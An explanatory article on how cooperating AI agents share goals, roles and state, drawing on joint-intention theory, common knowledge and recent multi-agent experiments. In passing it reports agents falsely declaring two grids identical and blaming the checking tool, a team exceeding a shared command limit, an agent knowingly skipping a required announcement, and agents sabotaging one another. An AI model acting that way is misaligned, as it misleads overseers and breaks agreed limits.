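# How cooperating AI agents keep a common task and check one another

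## What cooperating AI agents need to share, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as opening files, running programs or searching the web, and uses each result to choose its next step. Cooperating agents divide one job among themselves. Most now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some work in large teams. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes sixteen agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) over nearly 2,000 sessions. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

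Cooperating agents have to agree on what they are trying to produce, who does which part, what they may not do, how much of the work is done and when it is finished. Because no single agent sees the whole job, they can fail to agree from the start, or their agreement can lapse partway through while every agent carries on as if it still held.

### What an agent has to go on

A language model by itself only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model plus scaffolding, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The model writes a plan and a request, such as to open a certain file. The software opens the file and adds its text to what the model receives next. The model then writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the work is done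 or something stops it.

The model retains nothing between steps, so anything it needs to take into account must be in its context, which is everything it is given when it acts, including instructions, messages, documents, tool results and saved notes. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a prototype, Ark, that sends its model a context at each step that includes a general system prompt, the project's own instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, a summary of progress and the four most recent steps. Ark leaves out older steps because resending the full history every time would be impractical. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) uses "harness" to mean the code that assembles the context, runs the tool calls and decides which of them take effect.

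Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that telling a language model a new fact does not update it permanently. If a user mentions that Google has a new chief executive, the model will use that for the rest of the session, but the next user gets no benefit from it. Likewise, an agent gets no benefit from a fact that only its teammate has been told. *CoAgent* (2026) describes the context as append-only, so a value returned by a tool remains a fixed premise until the harness triggers a fresh read or adds a notice that the value has changed.

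Two copies of one model are in practice different workers once their contexts differ. When their contexts are nearly the same, the copies behave alike, but this doesn't mean they have agreed on anything. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game-building experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment each created a separate line of work and, without coordinating, gave it the same name, "mvp-game-loop", causing a collision.

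### How teams are arranged

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that most developers start with an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work among subagents. Each subagent works in its own context and returns a condensed result. The orchestrator keeps track of the overall goal, but it is also a bottleneck. If a subagent checking security finds a flaw that affects another subagent's design review, the orchestrator has to recognise that the flaw matters and pass the information on. Details are often lost after several such handoffs.

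Agents can also work as peers, with long-lived agents taking tasks from a common queue and working in parallel. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets such agents message each other directly. But an agent can only send a message about a conflict it has noticed, and peers working on separate parts often have no chance to notice one. Larger systems may use a router to deliver messages between agents by topic. If the router drops or misfiles a message, the system keeps running, but no agent acts on the message.

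Agents can also coordinate through a shared workspace, a database or set of files that all of them read and write. This makes findings available to every agent at once, although two agents may still pursue the same lead or contradictory approaches. The way the workspace is organised seems to matter a lot. Anthropic used dozens of agents to produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in early attempts they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after a move to a platform that kept a graph of theorem statements, from which the agents chose what to prove next; the proof took 11 days. The platform also made checking faster and finished theorems easier to find, so the graph was not the only change.

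### The task frame

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, are working together to extend an online shop's software. Their task frame is what they believe they are doing together, and it has five parts.

- The goal. Customers abroad should be able to pay in their own currency and receive an invoice.
- The roles. A adds the currencies and B builds the invoice page.
- The constraints. Neither agent changes a function that the other uses without announcing it, and neither touches live customer data.
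- The state of the work. This covers which functions exist, what inputs they need, and which changes are already in the common version.
- The test of completion. The full set of tests passes on the combined program, not just on each agent's part.

Agreement about the state of the work goes out of date first, because the state changes with every edit, while the goal may hold for weeks. Agents can also agree with each other about the test of completion and still get it wrong, even though the test may seem too obvious to spell out. *PARLEY* (2026), a set of puzzles in which two partners hold different information, includes a task in which the partners have to make two grids match. In one run the grids still differed in one place and the checking tool showed the difference, but both agents declared a perfect match, blamed the tool and stopped. Agents need to agree with each other to work together,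 but their agreement cannot replace checking the work itself.

### Two agents and one function

The shop's program contains a function, `get_price(item)`, which looks up what an item costs. A needs prices in several currencies, so it changes the function to `get_price(item, currency)` and updates every place that calls it. Meanwhile, B, which started from the same original copy of the program, writes an invoice page that calls `get_price(item)`. Both agents' tests pass. Because the agents edited different files, the version-control software combines their work without a warning. When a customer opens an invoice, the page fails because the function now requires a currency and the page doesn't provide one.

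Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, built a benchmark around faults of this kind. They run one and the same set of tests on each agent's change alone and on the combination. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the tests that fail with one change in place, and $F_{AB}$ those that fail with both, the interference is

$$\Delta = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|,$$

the number of failures that only the combination produces. For the main experiment they took 12 functions from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and scripted three sorts of change to each: a new name, an extra required input, or a different type of result. A model, GPT-5.5, then wrote code that used the function without seeing the change. The combined program failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the model first received a short, accurate message about the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs came out right.

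The 97% failure rate doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because the experimenters planted the change and told the model to use the altered function. When Xia and colleagues ran agents on 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had made and merged, only one run in 834 showed any interference. Their explanation is that human development and review had already removed the clashes from that history. The constructed tasks do establish how the failure happens, and that one well-informed message is usually enough to prevent it. The experiment did not test whether agents would write such a message unprompted in the middle of their own work.

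### Stale context, differing interpretations and knowing breaches

A departure is an action or belief of one agent that does not fit the task frame. Three different kinds of departure can cause broken invoices.

B's context is stale because A changed the function after B read it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines an observation as stale at a given step if it is still in the agent's context but a fresh read of the same source would return something else. In the paper's example, an agent reads that orders of 100 or more ship free, someone lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent's knowledge, and the agent then denies free shipping to an order of 60. The paper also tests three current models on 40 question-answering tasks in which a file's contents changed just after the model read them. Left to themselves, the models answered 15, 20 and 24 of the 40 correctly.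 When the files did not change, all three answered all 40 correctly.

Software can detect some of these cases more easily than others. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) distinguishes a direct conflict, where another agent has updated the file that an agent is about to write, from a stale dependency, where the update is to a different file that the agent's reasoning relies on. Ordinary merging tools look for overlapping edits, so they can catch a direct conflict. B's invoice page is a stale dependency, and it was merged without being flagged.

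Two agents can also interpret a task differently. Suppose B has the current function in its context and calls it correctly, but A took "price" to include sales tax and B took it to exclude tax. B adds the tax again, so every invoice is too high. Neither agent's context is out of date, and B could not find the error by rereading the file. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a clear case from the system's development. A lead agent told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage. One studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The developers responded by having the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. This makes misreading less likely but still possible, because agents give their orders in natural language.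 Bădică and colleagues note that earlier generations of agents used formal languages partly to avoid such ambiguity.

Or suppose that A has the rule against unannounced changes in its context and mentions it in its written reasoning, but changes the function without an announcement because making one would slow it down. We can call this a knowing breach without a theory of machine minds, because the record shows that A took account of the rule and acted against it. Agents have behaved far worse in experiments. Anthropic describes a case in which three agents with incompatible orders for one program sabotaged one another.

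An unannounced change looks the same to B whether A forgot the rule, misread it or ignored it, but the remedy depends on which happened. A notice of the change corrects stale context, and a question can clear up a difference of interpretation. Neither does much about a breach, where the harness has to refuse the action or somebody has to report it. To find the cause, an investigator needs to know what each agent had in its context when it acted. Stale context is usually the easiest to establish, by comparing versions. Misreading and breach are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the agent had the right text in its context.

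### Why each log can look correct

A careful reviewer can miss a conflict between two agents by reading their logs separately, because each log records what that agent received and did. In the shop example, A was told to add currencies, changed the function, updated every call it could find, and passed its tests. Nothing in A's log or B's would look wrong on its own, but B relies on a version of the function that A has replaced. Even a stale read shows up only when the reviewer compares B's log with the history of the file.

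Sometimes the merged program keeps running but gives wrong results. In another example from Xia and colleagues, one agent speeds up a shop's software by keeping copies of prices in a fast temporary store, and changes the existing update function so that it deletes the copy whenever a price changes. The other agent adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. After the merge, an item's price falls from 100 to 80, but customers still see 100. The first agent's change introduced the rule that every update must delete the stored copy, and the second agent never saw that rule.

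A limit shared by a whole team can fail in much the same way. Heng ran a team of three agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, that shared a limit of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for each run it used, but the team exceeded the limit in all five trials, by a factor of about three in the case Heng describes. When the running total was displayed, the team still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. This stopped only when the harness kept the count and blocked the 21st run. Five trials are too few to give the exact rates much weight. But the team exceeded the limit even when it could see the total, so missing information cannot fully explain the failure, and the other cause was that no agent was responsible for the limit.

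Reid and colleagues conclude that a group of agents is not necessarily safe even if each agent in it is. Reading the logs one at a time is still useful, because a single log may well show that an agent knowingly broke a rule, particularly if the agent wrote down its reasons. But this kind of review misses disagreements between agents.

### People in one room, agents in separate contexts

Human teams have the same problem in principle, but they get a lot of help with it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share, and "grounding" for the process of adding to it. Partners have grounded a remark when they mutually believe that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. As well as noticing signs of trouble, they look moment by moment for positive evidence of understanding,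 such as a nod, a fitting reply or continued attention.

Much of this coordination happens without talking. *Collaboration and control* examines the control rooms of the London Underground, where staff rely on tacit habits to coordinate scattered tasks. When the line controller changes a train's course, the colleague who makes the announcements notices what the controller is doing and tells the passengers, though the two hardly speak. Each also deliberately draws the other's attention by staring at a screen or speaking a little louder.

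Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured what happens without that view. A director told a builder how to assemble ten small Lego models that only the director could see. Among 28 pairs who could talk freely, half had a low barrier that hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director, and those pairs were much slower. Another ten directors taped their instructions for builders to follow later. These builders made many more errors, even though they could stop and rewind the tape as often as they liked.

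An orchestrator that writes an order and sees only the finished result is most like the director with the tape recorder. The subagent can reread its order, as the builders could replay the tape, but rereading does not correct a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed. Agents do have one advantage over people, because a harness can copy one agent's entire log into another's context. Doing this for every agent all the time is rarely practical because contexts have limited room, and Heng adds that privacy and authority restrict what each participant may see.

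People in a room can coordinate by looking, but agents in separate contexts have to do it explicitly, which involves four jobs. One is keeping a common record of the frame and of changes to it. This record should include the agents' commitments, which are promises about a future action or result that a partner may rely on. In the shop, a list of altered functions would have been a start.

They also need to detect departures, either through a separate overseer or through peer monitoring, in which teammates check one another. A detector is sound if it raises no false alarms and complete if it misses no real disagreement.

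The agents then have to verify that they agree. A may have sent B a notice about `get_price` without knowing whether B read it, and B may have read it without knowing whether A is counting on that. The notice is common knowledge only when everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Larger teams often aim for consensus, a state in which all properly working agents have settled on the same decision. Consensus is hardest to reach when a member is Byzantine, meaning it may behave arbitrarily and even send different messages to different partners.

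When the agents no longer share a common frame, they need repair, which is the steps by which they notice this and restore one. In the shop, somebody has to decide whether the invoice page should supply a currency or the function should work without one again, and then make sure that A and B do not each fix it in their own way.

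## What makes a goal joint

Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and coordinate by signs and rules, but nobody would call them a team. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast them with drivers who decide to travel as a convoy. The convoy seems to act more like a single agent with its own goals.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) show in *On Acting Together* that a convoy needs more than two drivers who each intend to do their part and know this about each other. In their example, one driver leads another until the follower knows his way home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. The convoy can also fail when neither driver gives up. The follower may see an odd turn, conclude that the leader is lost, and make other plans. Or the follower may pull over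 with engine trouble, and the leader may assume that the follower now knows the way and drive on. Even if the leader would stop, the follower may not realise this, and so may be afraid to pull over.

### Joint persistent goals

Levesque and colleagues first define a persistent goal for a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal $p$ if it believes that $p$ is not yet true, wants $p$ to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ will never be true, or that $q$, its reason for pursuing $p$, no longer holds.

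To extend this to two agents, they first try replacing belief with mutual belief throughout. Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. The attempt fails when one agent learns privately that $p$ is impossible. That agent must drop $p$, so the pair no longer has a mutual goal. Under the definition, though, the mutual goal lasts until the agents mutually believe that $p$ is impossible, which they don't yet. Ending the commitment as soon as mutual belief lapses would be no better, because any doubt about a partner would then end the team's commitment.

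Their solution is to require something weaker of each partner while the work goes on. An agent has $p$ as a weak goal if one of these holds:

- it does not believe that $p$ is true yet, and wants $p$ to become true;
- it believes that $p$ is true, and wants the partners to mutually believe this;
- it believes that $p$ will never be true, and wants the partners to mutually believe this.

Agents $x$ and $y$ then have a joint persistent goal if

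$$\mathrm{MB}\,\neg p \;\wedge\; \mathrm{MG}\,p \;\wedge\; \mathrm{UNTIL}\,[\,\mathrm{MB}\,p \,\vee\, \mathrm{MB}\,\Box\neg p \,\vee\, \mathrm{MB}\,\neg q\,]\;\mathrm{WMG}\,p .$$

$\mathrm{MB}$ stands for mutual belief between the two, and $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true. The opening clause means that they mutually believe $p$ is not yet true. $\mathrm{MG}\,p$ means that they mutually believe each of them wants $p$. The $\mathrm{UNTIL}$ clause means that they keep mutually believing that each has $p$ at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that $p$ is true, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone.

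The duty to tell partners follows from these clauses. Suppose A and B, the coding agents from the online shop, have the joint goal that foreign customers can pay in their own currency and get an invoice. B discovers that the shop's payment company cannot handle foreign currencies. B can no longer want $p$, because the theory requires an agent's goals to be consistent with its beliefs. But B must still have $p$ as a weak goal, since the two do not yet mutually believe that $p$ is impossible. Only the last option on the list remains, so B must want A to find out. The same reasoning applies if B privately finds that the work is finished. In both cases, B's commitment to the goal becomes a commitment to making what it found a mutual belief, and B normally has to send a message to do that.

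The 1990 definition of a weak goal has no case for a goal that has become irrelevant. Suppose the owner tells B alone that the shop will no longer sell abroad, so $q$ is false but $p$ is still possible. B must keep wanting $p$ until A and B mutually believe that $q$ is false, so B can stop only by getting A to believe it as well. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the 1991 paper list irrelevance, along with success and impossibility, as something the team has to communicate.

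An agent with a joint persistent goal also keeps working when it only suspects that its partner has stopped. Levesque and colleagues defend this as rational because the partner is committed to saying so if the work is futile. In effect, each agent can treat silence as a sign that the goal still stands. This is risky for software agents, whose partners may be silent because they crashed or because a router dropped the message. Levesque and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the agents can always eventually reach the right mutual belief.

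A joint intention can be defined as a group's joint persistent goal to have done an action while its members mutually believed, throughout, that they were doing it. This definition explains why people working together say "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way. It also explains why an agent may refuse to do its own part once it learns that its partner's part is impossible, since its part alone would not complete the action.

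### Plans that are still incomplete

A joint persistent goal tells the partners very little about how to divide the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, describe this in more detail in their theory of SharedPlans. Their main example is Kate and Dan making dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. To have a collaborative plan, they need

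- mutual belief in a recipe, meaning a set of smaller actions that together amount to making dinner, though the recipe may be incomplete;
- individual intentions that the dinner get made, and that the other person succeed with his or her part;
- individual or collaborative plans for the parts.

Plans usually start out partial. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without having chosen a recipe, and at that stage she only needs to know a way to find one, such as calling her mother. Groups also need agreed procedures for choosing recipes and deciding who does what. If someone fails at a task, the plan becomes more partial and the group has to fill the gap. This describes how coding agents work better than a theory in which the partners know every step from the start.

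Grosz and Kraus also separate intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. Kate intends to make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how. She only intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, so she needn't plan his cooking. But she must not knowingly get in his way. If their one lasagna pan is also the only pan suitable for spinach squares, she has to choose a different appetizer. She may also help if the egg whites won't whip.

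This rule covers only conflicts the agent believes exist. Kate and Dan don't know all of each other's plans, and Grosz and Kraus acknowledge that this can lead to hidden conflicts. B's broken invoice page is an example, since B could have written it while sincerely intending that A's currency work succeed.

The two theories disagree about whether an agent that gives up must tell its partners. Under a joint persistent goal, it must. Grosz and Kraus call this requirement rigid. In their theory, if Kate fails at the appetizer but still intends that there be dinner, she will consider telling Dan, because telling him may help rescue the meal. If she gives up on the dinner, she tells him only if some other intention leads her to, such as wanting him to cook with her again. Designers can build agents of either sort, but I think the strict rule is the safer default for agents in separate contexts,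 because B would not notice that A had stopped working, as a person sharing a kitchen would.

Some teams don't need a joint goal. Grosz and Kraus allow agents to contract out parts of the work, as when Dan gets his son to chop the onions. Dan only has to believe that his son will chop them if asked. Many subagents working for an orchestrator today are in the son's position, and for them a clear order may matter more than a shared plan.

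### Everyone knows, and everyone knows that everyone knows

Both theories rely on mutual belief. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, study its counterpart for knowledge, which differs from belief in that an agent can know only what is true. They write $K_i\varphi$ for "agent $i$ knows $\varphi$". For a group $G$,

$$E_G\varphi = \bigwedge_{i\in G} K_i\varphi, \qquad E_G^{1}\varphi = E_G\varphi, \qquad E_G^{k+1}\varphi = E_G\,E_G^{k}\varphi .$$

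$E_G\varphi$ means that everyone in the group knows $\varphi$. $E_G^2\varphi$ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and each further step adds another "everyone knows that". Common knowledge is all of these at once:

$$C_G\varphi = E_G\varphi \wedge E_G^2\varphi \wedge E_G^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

Let $\varphi$ be the fact that `get_price` now needs a currency. When B reads A's notice, both know $\varphi$, so $E\varphi$ holds. But A doesn't know whether B has read the notice, so $E^2\varphi$ does not hold. If B confirms and the confirmation arrives, $E^2\varphi$ holds too, but B can't tell whether the confirmation arrived, so $E^3\varphi$ does not hold.

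These levels can change what agents can do. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. Their father tells them both together that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice can then reason that if she were clean, Bob would have known at once that he was muddy. So she must be muddy, and Bob works out the same about himself. Each child already knew what the father told them, yet they could not have solved the puzzle without his announcement. Telling each child privately would not have helped. An orchestrator creates the same problem when it sends every agent the same notice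 separately, without saying who else received it.

### Two generals and a messenger

The coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses take from the computer scientist Jim Gray, shows that for some tasks no finite number of levels is enough. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone is defeated. Their generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too, and neither will attack if no message gets through.

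General A sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so A won't attack yet, and B knows this. B sends a confirmation, which also arrives. Now B doesn't know whether A received it, and A would not attack without it, so B holds back. A can confirm the confirmation, but then A has to wait to learn whether B received that message.

Sending more messages never helps. Suppose some plan lets the generals attack, but only together, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which they attack. The general who sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. The other general would then have to attack without having received it. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The number cannot be zero, because neither general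 attacks without any messages. Therefore any plan that rules out a lone attack also rules out attacking at all, even when every messenger gets through.

Halpern and Moses connect this with common knowledge. They prove that whenever generals with a correct plan attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that if messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge that would not have become so with no messages at all. (A clock that everyone sees can still make it common knowledge that it is five o'clock.)

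A reliable messenger doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose every message arrives, either at once or after a delay of $\varepsilon$, and nobody can tell which. The sender must wait $\varepsilon$ to be sure that the receiver knows, and every further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another $\varepsilon$, so the pair never reaches common knowledge. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) points out that this remains true even if the delay is a nanosecond. The obstacle is that a fact has to become common knowledge for every agent at the same instant, and in practice agents cannot guarantee that two things happen at exactly the same time. The infinitely many levels of common knowledge are not the cause, because the result also holds for systems in which each agent has only finitely many states.

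### What is enough in practice

This looks like a paradox, because people and computers coordinate all the time. Fagin and colleagues offer two ways to resolve it. The first is to measure time more coarsely. If a small delay doesn't affect the task, designers can treat agents who learn something within the same second as learning it simultaneously. The second is to require less than simultaneous action. Each of the weaker states in this table supports a weaker kind of coordination.

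| State of the group | What the agents can coordinate | Conditions under which they can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Acting at the same instant | Messages take a known, exact time, or all agents share a clock and delivery has a known time limit |
| $\varepsilon$-common knowledge | Acting within $\varepsilon$ of one another | Messages reach everyone within $\varepsilon$ of one another |
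| Timestamped common knowledge | Acting when each agent's own clock shows an agreed time | Delivery times and differences between clocks have known limits |
| Eventual common knowledge | All acting sooner or later | Every message arrives eventually |

If messages can disappear for good, the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack too. But they can make it very likely. If each messenger fails independently one time in ten, General A can send three and attack without knowing whether any of them arrived, and B will miss the order about one time in a thousand.

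Software agents rarely need to act at the same instant. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argue that joint behaviour does not need common belief (also called mutual belief) at any single moment. In their example, General Y has to move on before General Z arrives, so she sets traps behind the enemy and leaves a soldier to tell him. The next morning she receives a false report that Z has been captured. Z arrives at noon, learns of the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy's retreat. Each general believed in the plan when acting, although they never both believed in it at the same time.

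They call the condition action-stamped common belief. Whenever an agent acts for the group, it believes that everyone will do their part at the proper time, that each agent will believe this when it acts, and so on. They prove that this is equivalent to a simple rule: in every possible course of events, an agent acts for the group only if it believes that everyone does their part at the proper time. The endless levels of belief follow because the rule holds in every situation the agents consider possible.

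The difference could matter a great deal in a rescue. In another of their examples, rescuers enter a collapsed building and secure the roof because they have heard that a robot will come in two or three hours to remove it. The robot takes nearly eight hours to arrive. It cannot rule out that the rescuers have given up on it, so there is no common belief in the plan. A robot programmed to require common belief would refuse to proceed, and everyone inside would wait a week for a heavier machine. Under the weaker condition, the robot can start because the rescuers believed in the plan when they did their part.

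Friedenberg and Halpern call their condition necessary and sufficient only "in a sense", because they define joint behaviour so that agents act only when they believe the others will do their parts. They accept that looser cooperation doesn't require this. Their condition covers what partners will do but not their reasons, which fits Grosz and Kraus's example of a dinner that Kate may cook because she is hungry and Dan because he wants company.

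### Good enough for the purpose

Psychologists faced a similar regress in conversation. Clark and Brennan divide each contribution into a presentation and an acceptance. In a recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". He had spoken the whole question, but he did not succeed in asking it until she showed that she had understood. A listener may fail to notice a message, notice it without hearing it properly, hear it without understanding it, or understand it. A delivery receipt between two agents does not show whether the receiver understood the message.

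Clark and Brennan argue that some signs of understanding need no separate acceptance. If every "uh-huh" needed its own confirmation, a conversation would never end, just as the generals' messages never do. A fitting next remark shows that the listener understood and also moves the conversation on. For example, when one speaker gives a book number as "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the other says "thanks very much". In the shop, B's best reply to A's notice would be to call the new `get_price` correctly, which is better evidence of understanding than the word "understood".

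This is consistent with the theorem about the generals, who, unlike speakers, refuse to accept even a little doubt about the last message. Grounding still involves mutual belief, but Clark and Brennan relax how exact the understanding has to be, depending on the task. B has to get the function's inputs exactly right but needs only a rough idea of why A changed them.

They also argue that partners try to minimise their combined effort, not just the speaker's. It often takes less effort to say something rough and let the listener ask questions than to compose a perfect message. An orchestrator saves effort this way only if its subagents can ask questions before they start work.

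### Can real agents meet these conditions?

Taken literally, the theories set conditions that are too strict. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents have consistent beliefs and perfect insight into their own beliefs and goals. They also concede that suspicion at any level, even a belief that the partner thinks you are suspicious, rules out a joint commitment. Kaminka and Bowling, in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, note that builders of real teams have to approximate mutual belief, for example by assuming that communication never fails, and that these approximations sometimes break down. They therefore want agents to monitor one another for disagreement.

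Mutual belief is easier to reach than common knowledge because beliefs can be false. Halpern and Moses describe an "eager" pair in which the sender believes a message is common knowledge as soon as it is sent, and the receiver believes this as soon as it arrives. The sender is wrong until the message arrives, and an action taken before then may fail. The error ends within a known time if delivery always has a known limit, but it persists if the message is lost.

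Halpern and Moses observe that information inserted into every processor before it joins the system can be common knowledge from the start. A harness can do much the same by putting the same task description into every agent's context and telling each agent that all the others have it. Strictly speaking, later changes cannot become common knowledge through messages between the agents. This is a good reason to settle the goal and the constraints before the agents begin, and to use explicit updates mainly for the state of the work.

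All this assumes that an artificial agent can have beliefs and intentions at all. Halpern and Moses define knowledge in a way that is easy to satisfy. Each processor has a view, which is the information its knowledge depends on, and it knows $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true in every situation in which it could have that same view. It doesn't have to be aware of $\varphi$ or compute anything. The natural choice of view for a language-model agent is its context. By that definition, such agents clearly know things, and they forget things whenever the harness leaves older steps out of the context.

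In the shop, this definition means that B no longer knows what `get_price` requires once it has read the function, even if A never changes it. A could change it without B's context changing, so B knows only what the function required when B read it. If the harness locked the file, B would still know what the function requires.

But under this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its context, including facts the model doesn't use. The agents in *PARLEY* that declared two grids identical would count as knowing that the grids differed, because the checking tool had shown them the difference. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what it acts on. Halpern and Moses allow for this with a looser notion, in which an agent's beliefs may be any set of claims, true or false, as long as the set depends only on the agent's history.

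Intention can be treated similarly. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, offer their principles as specifications for artificial agents, and Grosz and Kraus also offer theirs as a guide to design. On this reading, an agent intends $p$ if it keeps pursuing $p$, looks for another way when one fails, avoids plans that it takes to conflict with $p$, and gives up only for the permitted reasons. A language-model agent can meet these conditions for a while if the goal stays in its context. Whether it meets them reliably has to be tested, and none of these theorists tested language models.

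It would be harder to show that an agent takes its partner's knowledge into account. B may use the new `get_price` correctly just because the notice is in its context, regardless of what it thinks A knows. *Unconfounding Common Ground* raises this problem for experiments on people, and proposes keeping the shared information the same and varying only whether it is common ground. For agents, an experimenter could give B the same notice in every run, tell B in half the runs that A has seen B's confirmation, and check whether B behaves differently.

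## When the relevant facts are divided among the agents

A team can go wrong because the agent that made a decision lacked or ignored a relevant fact. The remedy depends on whether any agent had the fact and shared it. If no agent had it, somebody has to fetch it, and longer discussion among the agents cannot help. If one agent had it but didn't share it, the team needs a way to get that agent to speak. If the agent shared it and the others ignored it, the team needs a way to get them to consider it.

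### When no agent has the fact

Suppose a customer of the online shop pays for an order, and the connection to the payment company drops before a reply arrives. The shop's agents see the same error message whether or not the payment went through. They must ship the order without charging the card again if the payment went through, and charge the card before shipping if it didn't. However well the agents reason, they will do the same thing in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

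Heng calls this observation aliasing and gives an exact condition for when it is fatal. Let $\Omega(x)$ be what the team observes in situation $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the set of actions that are valid there. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each observation. A policy that always picks a valid action exists if and only if

$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x)\neq\varnothing\quad\text{for every possible observation } y .$$

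A policy can always act validly if and only if all the situations that produce the same observation have at least one valid action in common. The policy does the same thing in each of those situations, so its action has to be valid in all of them. Conversely, if they share a valid action, the policy can pick that one.

The condition is about actions, so the agents don't always need the missing fact. For example, they could repeat the charge under a reference number that the payment company accepts only once, which is right whether or not the first charge went through.

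When no common action exists, the agents can still guess. Suppose $k$ situations look the same and no action is valid in more than one of them. An agent that chooses at random draws its action from the same distribution $P$ in every one of these situations, because it can't tell them apart. If $p_i$ is its chance of acting validly in situation $x_i$, then

$$p_1+\dots+p_k=P(C(x_1))+\dots+P(C(x_k))=P\big(C(x_1)\cup\dots\cup C(x_k)\big)\le 1 .$$

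The chances sum to at most 1, so at least one is $1/k$ or less. An agent that picks one valid action for each situation and chooses among these actions with equal probability succeeds exactly $1/k$ of the time.

Guessing works better if the valid actions partly overlap. With three situations whose valid actions are $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$, no single action is always right, but a random choice among $a$, $b$ and $c$ is right two times in three. When the valid actions don't overlap, a hint of $b$ bits sorts the $k$ situations into at most $2^b$ groups, and the guaranteed success rate is at most $1/\lceil k/2^b\rceil$. The agent therefore can't guarantee a success rate above one half unless the hint separates all the situations.

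Discussion among the agents doesn't change any of this. Each message depends only on what its sender has seen and on the earlier messages, so the whole conversation depends only on what the agents had seen between them when it began. If two situations look the same to every agent, the agents will have the same conversation in both and reach the same decision. Random choices don't help either, because the same argument applies to each possible sequence of coin flips. To tell the situations apart, the agents need a new observation, such as the result of a tool that queries the payment company.

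Suppose B has the payment company's confirmation in its context and A is about to charge the card. The theorem does not rule out success in this case, and a double charge would be a failure of communication.

The mathematics isn't deep, and Heng credits similar arguments in reinforcement learning and distributed computing. The argument is useful for distinguishing a lack of information from a lack of intelligence, which can look alike from outside.

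Heng's Study I compared the two directly with one model, gpt-6-sol. In each of 40 tasks, the agent received a log of 60 events in which three teams saved, undid and restored changes to one setting. It had to name the version in force after the last event. Each task came in two forms, one with the last event visible and one with it blacked out. The last event could be any of three operations, each of which left a different version in force, so an agent that couldn't see it had a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

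| Set-up | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40, 40 and 40 of 40 | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that cannot show the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that can show the event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

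None of the low scores is significantly above one in three. The model made no mistakes once it had the deciding fact, so it needed nothing else. The study could not have refuted the theorem, and it doesn't show how often real teams lack a deciding fact, because Heng removed the fact on purpose.

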